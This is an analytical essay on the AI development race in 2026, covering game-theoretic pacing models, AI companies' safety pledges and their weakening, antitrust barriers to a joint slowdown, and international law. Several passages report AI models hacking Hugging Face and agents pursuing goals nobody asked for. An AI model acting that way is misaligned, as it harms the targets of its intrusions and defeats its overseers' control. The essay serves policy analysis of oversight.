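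The bargain can survive even when one side's actions can't be verified. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries but must hand one over at fixed intervals. Stafford and Trager found numerically that the bargain still holds in some cases, for example when transformative AI is many discoveries away or accidents would do great harm. They did not test a version in which both sides can hide what they do.

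Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty without that offer, and added it after other countries objected. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave them leverage. But the treaty also required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, so it is weak evidence that a bargain can work without verification. Some studies also find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek the bomb.

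Another problem with sharing AI models between the United States and China, raised in a Lawfare article, is that either country could hand over an inferior model and secretly develop a better one. The article proposes a joint frontier laboratory instead. Stafford and Trager partly answer this problem, because the laggard they describe has already accepted that the leader will reach transformative AI first, so it loses less from the leader's hidden progress. A state that sees coming second as a threat to its existence would not accept those terms.

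### Is it a race at all?

The most common argument against slowing down is that a rival will keep going. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026). In the simplest version, which a Time article describes and then disputes, a safer lab that pauses might leave the future to a more reckless one, perhaps in China.

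Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this argument confuses what people are doing with what is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that does not show that any of them should want a horse. If AI is like this, a developer cannot justify endangering other people by pointing to its rivals' speed, and it should not assume that they would refuse to stop.

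*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. Most of these examples are poor evidence about restraint that nobody enforces, because laws and regulators caused much of it. A better example is the moratorium that biologists organised on some early recombinant DNA experiments, which was followed by research guidelines. Cloning is still relevant because many countries barely pursue it, even though they have no explicit deal with each other and Grace thinks it would make them more competitive.

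People can also be wrong about whether a rival is racing. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield argues that the physicist Leo Szilárd and the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg both joined a race against a rival that had chosen not to compete. Szilárd helped start the American atomic bomb project, but Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, three years before the American one ended. Ellsberg worked at RAND during the panic over Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union decided against a rapid missile build-up in 1958.

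Two cases chosen to illustrate a point can't show how often this happens. Starting the bomb project was also reasonable, given what Szilárd could know in 1939. Continuing for years without finding out whether the other side was still competing is harder to defend. AI companies are less likely to make this mistake about each other, since they see a rival's new model every few months. Governments could more easily misjudge a rival. China has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Stafford and Trager note, but a country can pursue that aim without racing to build superintelligence.

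*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* helps to explain why this argument has gone on for so long. When the danger is between the paper's two cutoffs, a developer that expects its rival to keep racing is right to race, but Grace is also right that the payoffs don't make racing necessary. Expectations can then settle the outcome, so repeating that a rival will never stop could help to make it true. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the people who expect a race are right, and reassuring the developers about each other would change nothing. If it is above the upper cutoff, a leader should slow down for a while even if its rival presses ahead.

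### Two firms, a shared view of the danger, and profit

The results in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* are for two firms, but there are more developers than that, and a firm that slows down needs all of its serious rivals to follow. Suppose a firm will hold back only if there is at least an even chance that every rival does. It needs to be only 50% confident if it has one rival, but about 84% confident in each if it has four who choose independently. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that the limit on how far firms go extends to any number of firms, but only if each one sees immediately when another stops.

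They also assume that firms care only about profit. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took harm to the rest of society into account. Askell and colleagues similarly treat the profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warn that describing companies this way may encourage them to behave like it. Askell and colleagues also think other motives will rarely push against responsible development. That seems too hopeful, because in the earlier example based on Karnofsky's scenario, two companies both released too early even though they cared only about avoiding a catastrophe. Fear of what a rival would do with the technology can have the same effect, and is likely stronger between governments than between companies.

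The least realistic assumption seems to be that both firms know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. Developers disagree about both, and one optimist is enough to prevent pacing. Using the numbers from the example, suppose firm A believes the hazard is a constant 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.4. Both value pacing together at 0.4, but A values racing together at 0.345 and B values it at 0.417. B therefore races, even if it trusts A completely. If the two started level, A could not keep either of them safe by slowing down alone, because B would cross the threshold anyway.

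## What have AI companies done to slow down together?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can hold back only if both want to. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all said within a single day that AI development should go more slowly. How far a rival can rely on a statement like this depends on what the speaker would lose by ignoring it. A company that ignores a statement of opinion loses some reputation at most. Rivals can rely more on a conditional commitment, especially if it spells out the condition and someone other than the company judges whether rivals have met it. They can rely most on a legal duty, because a court or regulator can punish a company that neglects it. So far, companies have made many statements and a few conditional commitments, but none has a legal duty to slow down.

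### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In a game of chicken, a believable promise to yield prevents the collision. If a careful rival trusted OpenAI's promise to yield, it could take its time without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to transformative AI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise is also better suited to a race with a clear leader. Anthropic led for about a week in November 2026, but nobody could say which company was closer to transformative AI.

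By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, provides that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

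Those conditions rule out weakening safeguards secretly or without limit, but they still let the most careless developer determine how low everyone else's standards can fall. Each decision to weaken a safeguard can also look harmless by itself. Suppose five companies each judge that dropping one safeguard would add a 2% chance of catastrophe, which seems small beside the danger a reckless rival has already created. If all five drop it and the dangers are independent, together they add an almost 10% chance of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a similar clause, under which the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

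In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 (Billy Perrigo, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Time, 2026). The company argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

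In a race where leads last weeks, keeping the old promise would have set Anthropic back and helped a rival. The new promise resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for the follower to catch up. But once a rival catches up, the promise's condition no longer holds and Anthropic can speed up again. OpenAI took only about a week to catch up with Fable 5.2 in November, so under this promise Anthropic would have had about a week for extra safety work.

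A company can weaken even a promise that does not mention rivals, because it also interprets the promise. OpenAI has pledged to pause development of any system that reaches its "critical" risk level until it can build better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed that line after they hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. By December, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), and had released both. OpenAI itself judged whether its controls were good enough, and they may well have been.

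### What the companies said in 2026

In a June essay on recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors), Anthropic said it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to check that other leading developers had stopped. It argued that stopping alone would only change who was in front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the company's conditions. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

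Developers in a stag hunt need this kind of assurance, but "we expect" makes it a forecast rather than a promise. Anthropic also gives up nothing until someone builds a way to check. A developer that planned to race could make the same offer. Even in a stag hunt, a fast developer does better against a careful rival, so it too would want its rival to expect restraint.

In late July, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than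 a pause itself. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of AI agents pursuing a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

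His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how models are trained as well as the finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
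- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies stop. He would limit any slowdown to the American companies' lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if it were longer. That lead has averaged about seven months, and he hopes to gain a year or two, so gaining the full amount would require either a larger American lead or slower Chinese progress.

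Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with it that afternoon (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). By evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called its direction correct but said that the details needed work. None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed. Altman did make one concrete promise, that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

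Fudenberg and Koh recommended much the same thing. Embedded evaluators could make a later agreement to slow down easier to keep, though they do not slow anybody down themselves. Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. The companies accepted four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, described it as the companies taking responsibility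 for safety.

The government added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire auditors a month before they know which standards the auditors will apply. An audit of this kind can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but it reveals little about how fast the company is developing AI, which the Accord does not limit.

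By then the leaders had made more specific proposals. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Anthropic offered to collaborate but disputed the measure they suggested.

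### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't justify them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because buyers lose when rivals agree to sell less. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the same form, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

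Companies that agree to slow down may have a different purpose from a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that pace each other both give up growth and gain only by avoiding a disaster, whereas a cartel gains at its customers' expense. Under the *per se* rule, however, a court would not examine that difference, and companies might not win under the rule of reason either. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

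Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found out how to make them safe. How much risk a company runs depends on the scheme's design, and Felstead compares several versions.

| Version | Legal risk | Value as reassurance |
|---|---|---|
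| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Low, because any developer can change its mind |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Uncertain, because one developer's failed test still holds back another's products | Higher, because an outsider decides |
| The developers sign an agreement with each other | High, because a court may treat it as illegal *per se* | Highest, if it includes checks and penalties |

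Features such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties would let rivals trust a pause, but they are also evidence that an agreement exists. A developer that uses them to reassure its rivals therefore creates evidence that others can use to sue it.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, built almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that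 the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's statement as proof of intent. They want triple damages and an injunction, but they don't claim the safety worries are fake.

To win, the plaintiffs must show an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to them, though companies can work together on safety for weeks without discussing speed. Even a weak case may lead a company to avoid useful safety talks rather than risk years in court.

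Amodei and Altman may both be right about the law, since they could have different activities in mind. Companies that compare test methods or warn one another about an incident run much less antitrust risk than companies that agree on how fast to train their next models. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

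An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but according to the plaintiffs in *Buist*, Congress had still enacted nothing by September.

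The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance could make safety talks less risky, but it would not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, so it is a poor basis for an agreement to limit the pace of development. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

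### Would a slowdown mainly protect the leaders?

Critics on the left and the right suspect that it would. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) grants that the companies may be sincere but notes that a slower pace would also help them strategically. Smaller developers had a related complaint in August, when the federal government kept its framework for evaluating models private. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) said the secrecy might give the largest companies a head start.

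In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and that the government be able to block a dangerous release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He says these rules would bind Anthropic too. The compute threshold would spare most small developers. Sacks mocked the proposal as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

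A slowdown can help the leading companies without being a trick. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, and they still want to slow down when the danger is high enough. The greater worry is that companies would choose terms that suit themselves, such as ones that ignore harm to everyone else or make it hard for newcomers to catch up. This is a good reason for a government to set the terms, and the critics and Amodei partly agree on that.

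### Do the companies mean it?

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. AI stocks fell after the September statements, when both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public.

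The companies' financial decisions are better evidence of their willingness to slow down than their statements. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying that the company had too much safety work to do, although it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic did not postpone its sale. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took this as a sign that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a value above $2 trillion. On the day of the White House Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

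On 18 November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitments. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included safety researchers and people who wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

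Amodei's November essay defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the company's best practices are still far from adequate.

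The wish to impress recruits plausibly explains how practices that require little sacrifice spread between companies. But a company that copied a slowdown would give up customers and its place in the race, and impressing a few recruits would not make up for that.

Another doubt concerns China, where Berkowitz observed that nobody was having a similar change of heart. Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, so he limits pacing to the size of the American lead and wants to keep export controls on chips. The objection is strong against a slowdown of a year or more, but much weaker against evaluators and auditors, who take up little of a developer's time.

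### What a company has to do now

The clearest duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Amodei names a third, SB 315, in Illinois. Anthropic supported these laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework released alongside Amodei's essay of the same name, describes transparency alone as no longer sufficient.

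SB 53 gives some voluntary promises legal force. A company that breaks its own published framework breaks the law, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. A developer can therefore legally use an escape clause or delete a promise. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

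The American government has delayed releases too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions covered releases but not development. A developer that cannot release a model can still use it for research, and the delay lengthens its deployment lag. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag makes racing in secret more tempting.

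Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the Accord has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make it binding. A company that misses the December deadline would embarrass itself and annoy the president, which may matter more to a government contractor than a small fine. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the evaluators have less enforcement power behind them. Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at an AI company can report it but cannot stop the work.

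No leading developer has published a contract that requires it to slow down when its rivals do. Amodei has proposed letting the government block dangerous releases and limiting the speed of automated research, but Congress has enacted neither proposal.

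## Which international norms and agreements apply, and where do they stop?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be or how quickly anyone may build one. International law still affects a race between developers, because it restricts what states may do to each other's projects and bans some weapons that AI might help to make. But international law mostly binds states. A company has to obey a treaty only once its government has passed laws to implement it, yet a handful of companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) sees this split in power as a central problem for global rules on AI.

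### Rules on force and on particular weapons

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or when a state defends itself under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model would later give its owner overwhelming power. The Charter therefore does not restrict the race to build such a model, but it does forbid states that are behind to attack the one that is ahead. China and the United States can each veto any Security Council resolution that would enforce the Charter against them.

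The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose bargain over civilian technology Stafford and Trager studied, forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance. It does not cover AI systems, although any of those members that used one to build a bomb would still break the treaty. A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty with the same clause would not prevent a new race, though it would give its members three months' warning.

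The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closer to governing development. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers methods that nobody had thought of in 1972. A state that trained a model specifically to design a biological weapon would arguably break it, but a company that trained a general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge of biology would not. Each member must also prevent banned work on its own territory, so the convention applies to companies indirectly.

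The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it, and then violated it by running a huge secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The Soviet violation is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can check whether the parties keep their promises.

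### Laws written for AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty requires governments to make sure AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each member must apply these duties to its public authorities but can choose other measures for private companies.

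The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence excludes most of what matters in a race between developers. It doesn't cover national defence, so a government could secretly build the world's most powerful military AI without breaching it. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is excluded too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

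The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell in Europe. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

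The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of its explanatory passages also exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used its best model only internally, to automate research, might therefore argue that the Act did not apply. Using the model this way could also give the developer its largest lead over competitors, as the example of the three-month lead showed.

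Export controls have more force than most treaties because they bind companies and carry criminal penalties. American rules have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But these controls are one competitor's laws, and they slow its rivals without slowing its own developers. A longer American lead could give American companies time for safety work, but it could also persuade China that the United States is trying to dominate it. About forty states coordinate their controls on civilian goods with military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it is voluntary and China is not a member.

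### What governments have promised at summits

Summit texts come closer to addressing the dangers of a race, but nobody can enforce them. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together, but they did not promise any limits on AI.

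At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. This is one of the few international texts that mention stopping development. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. Nobody could use the Seoul text to stop Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitment in 2026.

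Enthusiasm for such promises faded quickly. Chesterman recalls that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the next big summit was about "AI Action". Many attendees thought it was more a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

The United Nations includes the countries that other initiatives leave out. In 2024 it estimated that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred had joined none. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but cannot prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. The panel could still make a race less likely if it persuaded governments that the danger was great enough to make restraint worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model,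 a firm that thinks the danger is small won't slow down, no matter how much it trusts its rival.

Separate talks on military AI show how slowly governments can move. In 2013 a UN investigator called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In October 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed completing a draft treaty text in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a Peruvian ambassador then suggested taking a year longer, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

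On 21 November the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who act by consensus, agreed that experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether it would be binding because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. Even a strong treaty would cover the use of AI on the battlefield, so a company could comply fully while racing to build superintelligence.

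### How AI can weaken the law itself

International law has so far been too narrow or too slow, and AI may also change how well it works. *International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas, 2019) distinguishes three such effects.

AI creates situations that old rules do not fit, and states amend the rules. Chesterman gives the example of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. Some gaps are harder to close. Opinio Juris' *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026) argues that international law assumes someone can trace decisions and attribute conduct to an actor. A state normally answers for its own officials and for people acting on its instructions. If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had instead shut down a foreign power grid without anyone ordering it to, the victim would struggle to show that the United States had attacked it.

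*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) considers three ways machines could displace some of the work of international law. AI could help write rules and settle disputes, it could monitor and enforce compliance, or technical controls on behaviour could replace the rules. Chips that block unauthorised training runs would be one such control. Better monitoring would help rivals who want assurance, provided both trusted the monitoring system. In 2019, Maas thought a shift to automated international law unlikely.

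**Destruction** happens when AI gives powerful states abilities that make the law less attractive to them, so they stop obeying it or taking part in it. Maas expected this in important areas, even though states could in principle patch many of the gaps. In the terms of the first game, AI raises the reward for going fast alone, so a penalty that once deterred a state may no longer be enough.

### What may a state do about a rival's lead?

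Suppose a company in state A is months ahead of everyone else, and state B fears how A will use the technology. No AI treaty binds either state, and B considers stealing the model, disabling the data centre where the company is training the next one, or asking A to admit inspectors.

International law does not clearly forbid B from stealing A's model. No general treaty bans peacetime spying, although A can jail any spies it catches. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack computers to steal trade secrets for their own companies. That promise was not legally binding, and B could claim it wanted the model for national security rather than to help its companies. Governments also disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer without damaging anything violates sovereignty. France has said it can, while Britain has denied that any separate rule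 on sovereignty forbids it.

Disabling the data centre is much harder to justify. A missile strike is a use of force, and malware that destroyed the cooling system and ruined the chips probably would be too. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Legal experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre for the *Tallinn Manual* (2013) agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but they split over whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. The legal status of malware that only corrupted the training run is less clear, but it might still break the rule against coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide.

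B could plead self-defence, but A hasn't attacked it. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, is that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A's lead in AI would not meet that test, because A might never attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future bomb, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. A state with a veto could block such a resolution.

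A state may also break some of its obligations to another state that has wronged it, as long as its response is proportionate and involves no force. B can't rely on this, because A has broken no rule by letting its company train a model. If A had agreed to a limit in an AI treaty and then exceeded it, B could lawfully suspend promises it had made to A, such as a promise to supply parts for chips.

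B's last defence is necessity, which excuses an unlawful act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". If B had good evidence that A's company was losing control of its system, B might plead necessity for malware that did no physical damage, but the plea would not excuse a missile strike. It also fails if the state making it helped to create the danger, so B would have trouble using it if B had been racing too.

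B can ask for an inspection, but A is free to refuse. Even the IAEA inspects a country only with its government's consent. B could offer something in return, such as access to its own laboratories, and such a deal needs no change in the law.

The law thus favours the leader, because A's company and B are both allowed to race, but B is not allowed to use force to stop A. The deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which forbids threatening force as well as using it. The data centres in Plan A, which each side could destroy if the deal collapsed, are easier to justify legally, because a state can consent to acts that would otherwise wrong it. It is less clear whether A could withdraw that consent at the last moment.

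### Can old rules stretch?

Some old rules may require A to do more than this suggests. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Courts have since developed a duty for states to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders, and in 2025 the same court applied it to climate change. Under this duty, governments must also regulate private polluters. B could argue that the duty covers AI companies too, and that A must therefore assess the danger of its company's project and consult the countries at risk.

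Treaties can reach companies through states. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. Governments agreed to that rule before private companies did much in space. A similar rule in an AI treaty would address the objection that treaties bind only states.

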